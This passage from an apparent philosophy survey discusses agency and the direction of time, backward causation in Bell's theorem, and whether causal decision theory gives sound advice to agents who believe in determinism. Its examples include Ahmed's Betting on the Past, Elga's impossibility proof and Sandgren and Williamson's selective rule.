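A critic can object that this asymmetry appears only in a large-scale description, and that people happen to have eyes and hands suited to large things. Ismael answers that people's large-scale view of the world is no accident, and compares agents to water turbines. The physics of a turbine explains why its blades turn in the direction of the current, but turbines exist because engineers build them to exploit the current. Similarly, agents exist because the growth of entropy leaves records that a creature can use. A deer that can read the signs of a recent lion hunt does better than one that can't. Someone who could see every molecule in a pond would hardly predict its future any better, because she would also need to know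 about everything that might disturb it from outside.

Price's *The practical arrow* replies to another essay by Ismael, *The Open Universe*, which explains the sense that people can affect the future but not the past. Price agrees with her about the future but objects that she hasn't explained why people can't affect the past. The evidence that physics supplies runs in both directions, since choosing a doughnut can be as good evidence about someone's childhood as their childhood is about whether they like doughnuts. Price thinks the connection to the past breaks because people deliberate before they act.

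Price also argues that having a place in the world doesn't make an observer an agent. He imagines angels who sit on the shoulders of Berliners and predict what they will do. The predictions may change the Berliners' behaviour and so turn out false, which is the interference that Ismael describes, but the angels have no preferences and decide nothing. A mind that stood in the same relation to its own body would gather information about itself without using it and have no sense of controlling the future. Price thinks Ismael takes this point for granted, so he doesn't regard it as a serious disagreement.

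The disagreement is sharper over Price's example of agents who intervene in a virtual world where entropy falls as their own time passes. They would still act to bring about what comes later by their own clocks, so their practical arrow would point against the thermodynamic arrow of the world they act on. This shows that the two arrows need not align. But these agents live outside the world they control, and their own bodies and computers still obey the usual thermodynamics. Ismael deliberately restricts her question to agents who are part of the world they act on, with sensors and actuators made of the same matter, and for them the arrows coincide.

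The two explanations also apply to different parts of the past. Ismael's covers whatever has left a record, whether or not the agent has seen it. If a register in Berlin lists the woman's birth, her choice of doughnut will not change the entry. Price's explanation still works if every record has disappeared, because the woman's reasons for choosing are enough to spoil the evidence. But Price concedes that the orientation of agents probably reflects the growth of entropy, which they need in order to exist. If so, the inability to affect the past has a physical source even on his view, though the explanation works by way of the agent.

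### Hoefer's view from the inside out

Carl Hoefer proposed a more radical symmetry in a 2002 paper, which he has since reconsidered in *"Freedom from the Inside Out": Revisited* (2025). *Freedom vs. Eternalism* explains that he traced the problem of free will to the unnoticed assumption that time passes and the past is already fixed. In a deterministic block universe, states at different times entail one another, and no time has priority. The person at the lamp may therefore start with her decision and treat the past as following from it. *No Fixed past* uses this idea against the Consequence Argument, whose first premise is that she has no choice about the distant past.

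Hoefer is right that entailment alone doesn't show that the past controls her decision. But it doesn't follow that her choice explains the past as much as the past explains her choice, because the complete state of the world at 7:00 is what entails the state at 6:00, and her decision is only a tiny part of it. Brennan, in *Free Will in the Block Universe* (2007), considers the reply that her choice completely determines a very small region of space and time, and objects that this makes her free to do very little. Given the speed of light, the exact state of a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, about the size of a head, settles what happens at its centre for only a third of a nanosecond into the past or future, because over a longer interval something could have arrived from outside.

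Brennan's other objection is that people's actions make large differences later and hardly any earlier, and that a symmetry of entailment doesn't remove this asymmetry. He suggests that causation, not determinism, may have been the threat to free will all along. He adds that Hoefer could claim that people do have large-scale effects on the past, but he is unsure how well this would work, and the examples of the doughnuts and the lottery tickets count against it.

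Brennan also worries that if her decision is the starting point, it looks like a brute fact or a random event. Normally, she decides to switch on the lamp because she wanted to read, and that earlier want helps to explain the decision, but not vice versa. To restore the connection with her reasons, Hoefer seems to need either a special kind of causation by agents or an ordinary compatibilist account of choice. Brennan points out that an ordinary account might then be enough without the view from the inside out.

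### Free choice in Bell's theorem

The best-known scientific argument for taking backward influence seriously comes from quantum mechanics. In the 1960s, the physicist John Bell proved a theorem about pairs of particles that interact and then move far apart. Price explains it with a story adapted from the physicist David Mermin. Police interview pairs of twins separately and ask each twin one of three yes-or-no questions, chosen at random. The twins always give the same answer when they get the same question, but agree only a quarter of the time when they get different ones.

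The perfect agreement suggests that each pair of twins settled their answers to all three questions before they parted. But there are three questions and only two possible answers, so at least two of the settled answers must be the same. If the answers are yes, yes and no, for example, the twins will agree on one of the three possible pairs of different questions. If all three answers are the same, they will agree on every pair. The twins should therefore agree at least a third of the time when the questions differ, but they agree only a quarter of the time.

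Some pairs of particles behave like the twins. If two physicists each measure the spin of one particle in a pair, along directions that differ by an angle α, quantum mechanics predicts opposite results with probability cos²(α/2). This probability is 1 when the directions are the same and 1/4 when they are 120 degrees apart. Experiments have confirmed these predictions.

*Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (Norsen and Price, 2021) describes the two assumptions behind Bell's result. The first, local causality, is that influences travel from past to future, no faster than light. The second, statistical independence, is that the particles' earlier properties are uncorrelated with the measurements the physicists will choose. At least one must be false, and Bell preferred to give up local causality. He described the measurement settings as "in some sense free variables", and when Price wrote to him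 about backward causation in 1988, he replied, "When I try to think of it I lapse quickly into fatalism."

Price thinks Bell failed to distinguish two ways that settings and particles could be correlated. One is a common cause in the past that influences both the particles and the experimenter's choice. In a causal model, this adds an arrow into the setting, making the setting an effect. The physicists Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected that suspecting such a cause would discredit every experiment. If some hidden factor could make a coin flip match a patient's health, for instance, no drug trial would prove anything. Price and Norsen both accept this objection.

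The other possibility is that the setting influences the particles' earlier properties, in which case the experimenter can still choose the setting freely. Anton Zeilinger and his collaborators say their experiment pushes the latest time at which a common cause could have arranged the results back by about 600 years. As Price points out, this doesn't affect a hypothesis that puts the explanation in the future.

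Price argues that Bell's worry about fatalism is the ancient argument for fatalism in a new form. The worry is that if an astronomer's choice of measurement influences the past properties of light from a distant galaxy, those properties matched her choice for billions of years before she made it. If the truth of statements about the future already rules out free will, there is none left for backward influence to remove. If it doesn't, a match between her choice and the light's earlier properties doesn't rule out free will either. Backward influence poses a special threat only for someone who thinks that the old argument is valid and that statements about the future, unlike those about the past, are not yet true or false. Physicists who accept the block universe can't easily hold the second of these views.

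The bilking argument fails here as well. To bilk the experiment, someone would have to discover the relevant spins before choosing which directions to measure. But the only way to discover them is to measure in those directions, and by then the supposed later cause has already happened. Quantum mechanics therefore seems to meet the condition Dummett required.

Norsen raises a different objection, that backward influence also violates local causality, which physicists who suspect a common cause want to save. Price replies that he wants to keep a weaker principle, which lets influences run forward or backward in time but not jump directly between distant places. The choice of measurement on one particle would affect the other through an influence that runs back in time to where the particles separated and then forward again. Norsen doubts that fundamental physics can distinguish this indirect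 influence from a direct one, and says that without the distinction the weaker principle would forbid nothing.

Price's view of causation makes the proposal harder to interpret. If the direction of causation depends on agents, backward influence may not seem to be a fact about particles. He answers that patterns of correlations differ objectively. From our standpoint, some look as if all influence runs forward, and others look as if some of it runs backward. But he also grants that Bell's reading and his own share the same correlations, and that in an important sense it doesn't matter whether we call them predetermination or backward causation.

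Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, keeps the correlation without any backward causation, by weakening the definition of a free choice. On the usual definition, a choice is free only if everything outside its future light cone, the region that a light signal from it could reach, is independent of it. If A is the choice and Q is any fact outside that region, this requires

P(Q | A) = P(Q) = P(A □→ Q)

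Fourny calls this independent free choice and contrasts it with contingent free choice. Under contingent free choice, a person could have chosen differently, but a correct prediction of her choice would then have been different too. He finds the same division in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers assume independent free choice and one-boxers assume contingent free choice. An experimenter with contingent free choice could have picked another setting, and the particles would then have had different properties, although her choice would not have caused them. Similarly, Drescher says that if he had not raised his hand, the ancient state of the world would have been different, although his choice would not have caused the difference.

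## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

On Gary Drescher's account, he can choose whether an ancient state of the world had a certain property, but all he gets from the choice is a raised hand. He would have more reason to care about the ancient state if someone offered him a bet on it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed used such bets to argue that causal decision theory is false, because it advises people who believe in determinism to take bets they are certain to lose.

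### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Alice has to choose between two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world at some past time, such as yesterday, was one that would cause her to take Bet 2. Suppose she is sure that she chooses freely and that earlier events determine her choice.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
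| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If P is true, Bet 1 wins $9 more than Bet 2, and if P is false, it loses $9 less. Alice can't affect what the world was like yesterday, so CDT uses the same probability p that P is true for both bets:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it.

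But Alice can't win Bet 1. If she takes it, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before choosing. EDT uses the probability of P conditional on each choice, which is 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so it recommends Bet 2. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet. Ahmed adds in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that a bookmaker could be certain of making a dollar each time someone takes Bet 1.

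Two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible, but Ahmed says that under the usual forms of CDT, Alice can't cross them out. If she could, she would be left with a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2. Before she chooses, Alice thinks that P may be true. CDT keeps that probability, p, when she evaluates Bet 1, because taking Bet 1 would not change the past. Winning $10 therefore gets a weight of p, even though she knows it won't happen.

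Another reply relies on Huw Price's view that causation depends on the standpoint of a deliberating agent. If Alice's choice causes P to be true or false, CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation, since it would make every human action a cause of the past events that determined it. He says anyone who accepts the result can instead read his argument as showing that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

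Defenders of CDT can also point out that Alice's situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Some of them recommend taking both boxes even when the predictor is perfect, although people who do so always get only $1,000. Ahmed sees two differences. First, everyone he tried his example on, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory didn't really recommend Bet 1. Second, many sensible people believe that their free choices have determining causes, but hardly any believe in a perfect predictor.

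Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give an example where the causal formula recommends a losing bet even more strongly. Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together entail that she won't bet. The causal formula values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90 and refusing at $0. But if she bets, H is false and she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to bet hoping for an outcome that would require different laws. They mention that some causal decision theorists think she should bet.

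### What the bet is about

In the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the wording of Betting on the Past makes Ahmed's verdict look more obvious than it is. "The past was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2" may mean little more than that she will take Bet 2, and not by chance. On that reading, she can make the proposition false by taking Bet 1, so CDT recommends Bet 2 and the case is not a counterexample to CDT.

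Ahmed's paper has a more exact version in which the agent raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. To evaluate P in another possible world, we combine that world's ancient state with the actual laws. P can therefore be true in a world where a small miracle leads her to raise her hand. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the ancient state would have been the same whichever bet she took, so whether P is true doesn't depend on her choice.

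Schwarz thinks the word "actual" still causes problems, and gives an example that doesn't involve determinism. One bet pays $1 if everything is just as it actually is and costs $10 otherwise. The other pays $10 if something is different from how it actually is and costs $1 otherwise. Nobody could lose the first bet. But suppose you are going to take it. If you had taken the other bet, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems you would have won $10. According to CDT, you should then turn down a bet on a logical truth. The mistake is to use one meaning of "actually" when judging that the first bet can't lose and another when asking what would have happened. To avoid this in Alice's case, P should specify a particular system of laws and, ideally, list the ancient states of the world that would make P true.

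CDT's recommendation also depends on how the bookmaker settles the bet. He can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he may pay based on what he sees Alice do with her hand. In that case her winnings depend on something she controls, and CDT recommends Bet 2. The bet is a real test of CDT only if Alice cares about the ancient state itself.

Schwarz imagines that she likes raising her hand, but strongly wants the ancient state to be one that leads to her lowering it. He reports no strong intuition about this case, but thinks raising it looks better. The ancient state she wants is in effect a prediction that she will lower her hand, and she can't affect whether that prediction was made. Described this way, the example is much less likely to change the mind of someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Still, if she is right about the laws, she will get what she most wants only if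 she lowers her hand.

### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz does agree with Ahmed about a different example. Suppose Alice is almost certain that a deterministic theory L states the true laws of nature. She has to affirm or deny L, and cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her. She can't affect whether L is true, so it seems obvious that she should affirm it.

According to CDT with small miracles, she may deny L. Suppose L is true and she is going to affirm it. If she had denied it instead, a small miracle would have occurred in her brain, making L false and her denial correct. Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. She will be wrong, but she would also have been wrong if she had affirmed it, because a miracle would then have made L false.

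| | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | right | right |
| L is true and she will deny it | wrong | wrong |
| L is false and would be false either way | wrong | right |

Suppose she gives L a probability of 0.99, and let q be the probability that she will affirm L if it is true. Affirming L is then worth 0.99q and denying it is worth 0.99q + 0.01, so denying L is better by 0.01, the probability that L is false. McNamara derives the general result that CDT always permits the bet against L, and requires it if the agent gives any credence to L's being false whatever she does. Alice's confidence in L gives her no reason to affirm it, because it only makes the first two rows more likely, and her options are equally good in those rows.

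The same calculation applies to Betting on the Past. If Alice takes Bet 1, she loses $1 and no law is broken. If she takes Bet 2, then on Lewis's theory she would have won $10 had she taken Bet 1 instead, but only because a small miracle would have occurred. So in every situation CDT considers, Bet 1 wins only if a law is broken. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting $1 at ten to one that the laws of nature will be broken within the next few minutes, although Alice is certain that they won't be.

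Dorr's theory of counterfactuals avoids both verdicts. It holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, so Alice should affirm L. P then depends on her choice, so she should also take Bet 2. Schwarz thinks this has a drawback. If Alice lowers her hand, the ancient state is the one she wanted, but lowering her hand didn't make it so. Nobody could praise her for bringing it about, and she would rather have raised her hand. He therefore finds it hard to see what was good about lowering it.

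Kment also describes a bet that causes trouble for Dorr's theory. The payoffs are the same as before, but the proposition is now that the state the actual world was in at noon yesterday, combined with the laws of nature, necessitates that Alice doesn't raise her arm. In Dorr's theory, yesterday's state depends on her choice, but the truth of the proposition doesn't, because it refers to the state the world was actually in. According to CDT, she should therefore raise her arm, which is certain to lose her $1. Schwarz's warning applies fully to this bet, because the bet depends heavily on the word "actual". In the situation where Alice would have won, the bet would have paid out according to a state that never occurred there.

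### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no other way of working out what would happen can give the natural causalist answer to both kinds of bet. His proof covers every theory on which an option's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes it. In EDT, the supposition is made by conditioning, and in the main versions of CDT, by counterfactuals or dependency hypotheses. The proof assumes only that supposing an option gives it a probability of 1, and that agents with the same probabilities make their suppositions in the same way.

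Let D be the proposition that a certain deterministic theory states the laws of nature, which have no exceptions. The agent is more than 50% confident that D is true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. H is only about the state in 1900, so it can be true even if D is false.

She faces two decision problems with the same probabilities. In Betting on the Laws, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0. In Newcomb on the Past, she gets a large value M if H is true and a small additional value T if she keeps her hand down. Elga argues that a causal decision theorist should want her to raise her hand in Betting on the Laws, because she thinks D is probably true. In Newcomb on the Past, she should keep it down, because she can't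 influence H and keeping it down is better by T whether or not H is true.

Two combinations are impossible. If H and D are both true, the state in 1900 and the laws entail that she raises her hand, so she can't keep it down. If D is true and H is false, the state in 1900 and the laws don't entail that she raises it. But D is deterministic, so they must entail one thing or the other, and therefore they entail that she keeps it down. If D is false, she may do either. The probabilities under each supposition are therefore:

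| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1, and no entry is negative.

In Betting on the Laws, raising her hand is worth a, the probability that D is true if she raises it. Keeping it down is worth d + f, the probability that D is false if she keeps it down. To recommend raising it, a theory needs

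a > d + f

In Newcomb on the Past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. To recommend keeping it down, a theory needs

a + b − d < T / M

The recommendation has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b must be at most d. Then a is also at most d, and therefore at most d + f, which contradicts the requirement for Betting on the Laws.

The conflict arises because the theory has to treat H as something the agent can't influence. Supposing that she keeps her hand down must therefore leave H at least as probable as supposing that she raises it. But if her hand stays down, H can be true only if D is false. On that supposition, D is at least as likely to be false as H is to be true, which makes denying D look at least as good as endorsing it.

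Elga also proves that no way of supposing can keep her opinions about both H and D fixed. Suppose she is 90% confident of D and 50% confident of H. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so her confidence in D can't exceed her 50% confidence in H. If she keeps her hand down, D can be true only if H is false, which again limits her confidence in D to 50%. So a person who thinks a deterministic theory is probably true can't compare her options while keeping all her opinions about the past and the laws.

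A causal decision theorist therefore has to give up one of three things: the advice to bet on D, the advice to keep her hand down in Newcomb on the Past, or the method of valuing options by supposing them. The second conflicts with EDT, and with CDT combined with a theory of counterfactuals like Dorr's. Elga suggests that giving it up might be tolerable because the agent in Newcomb on the Past has such eccentric values. A causal decision theorist could also hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other, but she would then have to say what to do in a problem that combines the two. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) defends CDT by denying that it must use counterfactual rather than evidential suppositions in both problems. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, doesn't choose among the three and says he wishes he didn't have to.

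### The predetermination problem

Elga gives the impossible combinations a probability of zero. The usual argument for two-boxing seems to require CDT to give them a positive probability. Toby Solomon asks what happens if it does, and calls the result CDT's predetermination problem.

Suppose Alice faces Newcomb's problem and thinks that the past and the laws of nature may determine that she takes both boxes. To evaluate taking only one, she needs a value for taking one box in a world whose past and laws determine that she takes both. That outcome is impossible, so it has no value. Under the reasoning that supports two-boxing, she must still keep the positive probability she gave to that past and those laws, because her choice doesn't influence them. One term in her calculation is therefore a positive probability multiplied by an undefined value, which makes the whole sum undefined.

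Pruss (2010) had raised a similar difficulty in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*. He argued that a causal decision theorist in a deterministic world is trying to estimate the values of two options, one of which has no value. He concluded that someone who is sure of determinism can't deliberate consistently. This goes beyond van Inwagen's complaint about deliberation, because even if Alice can consistently regard both options as open, she still needs a value for each.

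The problem arises even if Alice isn't sure of determinism. She only has to think the past might determine this particular choice, even if events elsewhere in the universe are random. Treating her decision as the option, instead of the movement of her hand, doesn't solve the problem, since the past might determine the decision too. A fact about the future, such as that she will take both boxes, causes no problem if nothing outside her influence entails it, because she would make it false by taking only one.

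Solomon describes three ways to avoid the problem, each with a serious drawback. Alice could calculate her expected values on the assumption that nothing determines her choice in advance. The values would then be defined, but she would be ignoring a possibility that her evidence supports.

She could instead give the impossible combinations no weight and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If she is certain that her disposition determines her choice, this gives the same values as conditioning on each option. On this approach she should take one box, a conclusion most causal decision theorists reject. Other ways of redistributing the weight can favour two-boxing, but many natural ones favour one-boxing once she is sure enough that the past determines her choice.

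Her remaining option is to assign values to the impossible combinations anyway, by asking what would have happened if she had taken one box after a past that leads to her taking both. Lewis's small miracles provide an answer that makes two-boxing rational again. But the same method assigns a value of $10 to Alice taking Bet 1 when P is true, so it leads her to take the losing side in Betting on the Past. Solomon presents this as a challenge for causal decision theorists, not as a refutation.

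### Whether these are decisions at all

Joyce took a position close to the first of these in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book. As Kment reports it, Joyce discusses a version of Betting on the Past in which the agent is highly confident of a deterministic theory but not certain. If the theory is true, only one of her bets is compatible with the past and the laws, so she has no real choice. Joyce concludes that she should evaluate her options assuming the theory is false. Taking Bet 1 then no longer guarantees a loss, and it is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so he recommends Bet 1.

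This view allows that people in a determined world may be free in other situations. McNamara reports that Joyce, in conversation, allowed that someone who is certain of determinism can still see herself as free, and attributed the trouble to special features of these problems. Elga's second result gives him some support. CDT tells people to compare their options while holding fixed whatever they can't influence, and in these problems no way of supposing the options holds all of that fixed. Schwarz is tempted to say there is no fact about what Alice should do in either problem, because the kind of supposition CDT relies on may be undefined there.

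But it is hard to believe that Alice has no choice, since she can meet Pereboom's conditions for rational deliberation even if she is sure of determinism. Kment doubts Joyce's claim for a similar reason. The past could determine what she does by determining that she makes a genuine decision to do it. If she is certain of determinism, as in the original example, Joyce's method also gives her nothing to evaluate, because she has ruled out every case in which he thinks she has a choice.

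Kment's main counterexample is a bet on determinism itself. Someone who is very confident of determinism can bet for it or against it:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | wins nothing |
| Bet against determinism | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

By Joyce's reasoning, the bettor should consider only the case where determinism is false and bet against it to win a dollar. If she is 99% confident in determinism, she gives up an expected gain of $990,000 for an expected loss of almost as much. Joyce could try to restrict his method to certain problems, but he would need a reason to exclude this one, since her choice here is no less determined than in Betting on the Past.

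Ahmed objects that if CDT doesn't apply to determined choices, any evidence for determinism is also evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people like us. A decision theory should cover the choices people actually face, whether or not those choices are free in a sense that excludes determinism. Alice will take one of the bets however philosophers classify her situation. She knows that Bet 2 will leave her a dollar richer and Bet 1 a dollar poorer, which gives her a reason to take Bet 2 even if CDT doesn't apply to her case.

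He adds that denying determinism doesn't remove the problem, and gives an example in which the laws involve chance. Suppose they give a proposition Q about the ancient past a probability of 20% if Alice raises her hand and 80% if she lowers it. Raising it wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. CDT recommends raising it, since that is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, and people who lower them gain 20 cents. Joyce's reply doesn't apply here, because both options are compatible with the past and the laws. However, this example is also less of a threat to CDT than the original, because no outcome is impossible and neither option guarantees a loss. Alice is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's problem with an 80% reliable predictor, and a causal decision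 theorist who takes both boxes there can raise her hand here for the same reason.

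## Revised rules of choice for determined agents

Alice can work out before she chooses that Bet 1 will lose her $1 and Bet 2 will win her $1, yet the usual forms of CDT recommend Bet 1. Philosophers who think she faces a genuine decision have looked for a rule that recommends Bet 2. The rule should also recommend affirming the deterministic theory L when she is almost certain that L is true. To still count as a causal theory, it should recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or its defenders should at least explain why a determinist should take only one.

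### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson change which outcomes an agent takes into account. Their character Simone is 99% confident that she would win a car if she bet, but she knows she could win it only if the laws of nature were different. They accept that "If Simone bet, she would win a car" may be true, and that she may in some sense be able to bet. But they deny that the car gives her a reason to bet, because facts she can't influence rule out her betting and winning.

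Their rule, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps:

1. For each option, cross out the dependency hypotheses under which taking that option would break the laws.
2. Scale up the agent's credences in the remaining hypotheses until they add up to 1.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected value under these new credences.

In symbols, the value of an option A is

U(A) = Σ C(K | not D) · V(A & K)

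where C is the agent's credence and D is the proposition that one of the hypotheses crossed out for A is true.

When Alice evaluates Bet 1, she crosses out the hypothesis that P is true, which leaves a certain loss of $1. When she evaluates Bet 2, she crosses out the hypothesis that P is false, which leaves a certain gain of $1. She should therefore take Bet 2. By the same reasoning, Simone would lose $10 by betting and nothing by refusing. Under ordinary CDT, Alice could ignore an outcome only by giving no credence to the hypothesis it belongs to, and she can't do that with P, which may well be true. The selective rule lets her ignore the possibility that P is true when she evaluates Bet 1 and still consider it when she evaluates Bet 2.

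In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box contains the million and that it doesn't. A determinist thinks the past and the laws rule out one of her options, but she doesn't know which, so she excludes nothing. Under either hypothesis, taking both boxes is still better by $1,000. Most ordinary decisions are like this, so a determinist can usually go on using causal decision theory.

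Sandgren and Williamson also have an example that makes trouble for Joyce's suggestion that agents in these problems have no real choice. There are three options and three hypotheses, each of which rules out one option:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 (ruled out) | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 (ruled out) | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 (ruled out) |

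If the agent gives the hypotheses equal credence, ordinary CDT values A at about 33 and the others at about 7, so it recommends A because of a prize she can't win. The selective rule values A at 0 and the others at 10. She still seems to have a decision to make, because two options are open to her whichever hypothesis is true. But she doesn't know which two, so advice to choose among the open options wouldn't help her.

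Crossing out outcomes and EDT both give the $10 no weight, so a critic may suspect that crossing out outcomes is just a form of EDT. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the reasons differ. EDT gives the $10 no weight because taking Bet 1 would be conclusive evidence that P is false, whereas Alice ignores it because trying to win it would be futile, given what she believes about the laws. Ahmed claims that any causal theory must give weight to what would happen if an agent acted otherwise, even in worlds she is certain are not actual. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she needs causal reasoning to calculate expected values, but can use other reasoning beforehand to decide what goes into the calculation.

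Ahmed also argues that views of this kind lead to one-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. One can describe any fallible predictor as a lottery between a predictor who is certain to be right and one who is certain to be wrong. If an agent used these two possibilities as her hypotheses, she would exclude the outcomes that don't fit them, and her values would match those of EDT. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the two possibilities aren't dependency hypotheses, so the agent may not use them. Their rule's advice therefore depends on how she divides the possibilities.

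The advice also depends on how sure Alice must be that an outcome would break the laws before she crosses it out. Suppose she is only 99% confident that the truth of P would determine that she takes Bet 2 and that its falsity would determine that she takes Bet 1. If crossing out requires certainty, she crosses nothing out and Bet 1 is again better by $9. If it requires only high confidence, she should take Bet 2, but then some tiny difference in confidence will reverse the advice. A third possibility is to let her cross out whatever she knows would break the laws.

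Sandgren and Williamson don't choose among these standards. In favour of the strict one, they point out that causal decision theorists already take unlikely combinations seriously, such as taking both boxes when the million is there. But hardly anyone is certain of determinism, so on the strict standard the new rule would rarely differ from the old one and would still recommend Bet 1 to most people in Alice's position.

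### Keeping the laws fixed

The selective rule doesn't solve Betting on the Laws. Alice doesn't know whether L would lead her to affirm L or deny it, so she has nothing to cross out. If a small miracle would have accompanied the choice she doesn't make, CDT still permits her to deny L, even though she is almost certain it is true.

Williamson and Sandgren address this problem separately in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). They observe that the obvious calculation gives the right answer. If Alice's two hypotheses are that L is true and that L is false, affirming L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01. Everyone agrees that she can't causally influence the laws, so these look like good dependency hypotheses. They fail to qualify only because Lewis's theory of counterfactuals implies that if L is true and Alice affirms it, L would have been false had she denied it.

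One way to make L less fragile is to allow impossible worlds, as Daniel Nolan does in his theory of counterfactuals. An impossible world is a way things could not have been, such as one where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle. On this approach, the closest world where Alice denies L has the same past as ours, and L is still true there, even though that past and L together entail that she affirms L. Her denial is wrong in that world, so she should affirm L.

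The theory has to limit how impossible the closest worlds can be. Otherwise, the closest world where Alice denies L might be one where she also affirms it, since that world would match the actual one better. She would then be right even if she denied L, and CDT would again permit her to deny it.

Dorr's theory also keeps L fixed, and it does so without impossible worlds. Williamson and Sandgren object that it fails when the bet is about history. Suppose that Alice is certain of determinism and, after many experiments, almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. If she has to affirm or deny that it was, CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals permits her to deny it, for the same reason that CDT with small miracles permits her to deny L. If she had chosen differently, the past would have been different, so she would have done no worse. Dorr thinks it harmless to say that microscopic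 facts about the past would have been different, but an agent who follows this theory can still lose money by betting against what she believes.

Readers who distrust impossible worlds may prefer the other solution in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which treats the bet as being about the actual world. L may be false in the nearby world where Alice denies it, but it's still true that L holds in our world, so she would lose a bet about our world by denying L. Scientists who debate the laws presumably want to know about our world too.

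But a bookmaker could stipulate that the bet is not about our world in particular. Williamson and Sandgren reply that such a bet isn't a coherent decision. They say that in a genuine decision, what her options would lead to can't depend on which option she takes, and in this bet it does. This is uncomfortably close to Joyce's reply to Betting on the Past, which they reject. To explain away the intuition that she should still affirm L, they suggest that people confuse this bet with the ordinary one.

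Keeping the laws fixed makes Betting on the Past harder, because P then stays the same whichever bet Alice takes, and Bet 1 is $9 better. She therefore also needs the selective rule. The two changes work together in another example, where a physicist friend tells Alice that if L is true, it determines that she won't affirm it. Her confidence in L stays at 0.99, so CDT with fixed laws still values affirming L at 0.99. But if she affirms L, L must be false. The selective rule excludes the case where she affirms L and L is true, so it values affirming at 0 and denying at 0.01. Denying L is therefore the better choice, even though it is probably a mistake.

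### Counterfactuals without miracles or a different past

Gallow also wants CDT to use counterfactuals that hold fixed both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe, but he derives them from causal models. To find out what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, we intervene on her choice in the model. If her choice doesn't influence whether the laws are broken, then they would not have been broken. Anyone can draw a model with no arrow from her choice to a violation of the laws, so Gallow has to explain when a model is correct.

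He gives three conditions for a model with a single equation:

- Its variables must be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values is possible.
- The equation must keep holding when the causes vary, in all the possible worlds that are not too different from ours.
- The model must not leave out any influence of one cause on another.

By this standard, an agent's choice influences whether there is a miracle only if some rule connects the two in all of these nearby worlds. The rule may use other variables too, but it must give different results for different choices.

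Suppose she takes a certain bet and no miracle occurs. If the nearby worlds contain small miracles, as Lewis thought, then in some of them a miracle leads her to take the same bet in a slightly different way. The same choice then occurs both with and without a miracle, so no rule can connect her choice to whether a miracle occurs. If the nearby worlds instead have slightly different pasts, as Dorr thought, no miracle occurs in any of them. The only rule that fits is that no miracle occurs whatever she chooses, so her choice doesn't influence whether one occurs. Gallow argues similarly about the exact initial conditions. Either they are the same in all the nearby worlds, or the same choice occurs with several different initial conditions.

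This argument requires more than one nearby world where she makes her actual choice. Many theories of counterfactuals consider only the actual world when the supposition is already true. Gallow uses an example from history to explain why a theory of causal influence should consider other worlds too. If Jesus had never been born, there would have been no Catholic Church and no Defenestration of Prague. But the birth of Jesus didn't by itself determine that the Defenestration would happen, because a slightly different birth could have led to a very different history, which we would miss if we considered only the actual birth.

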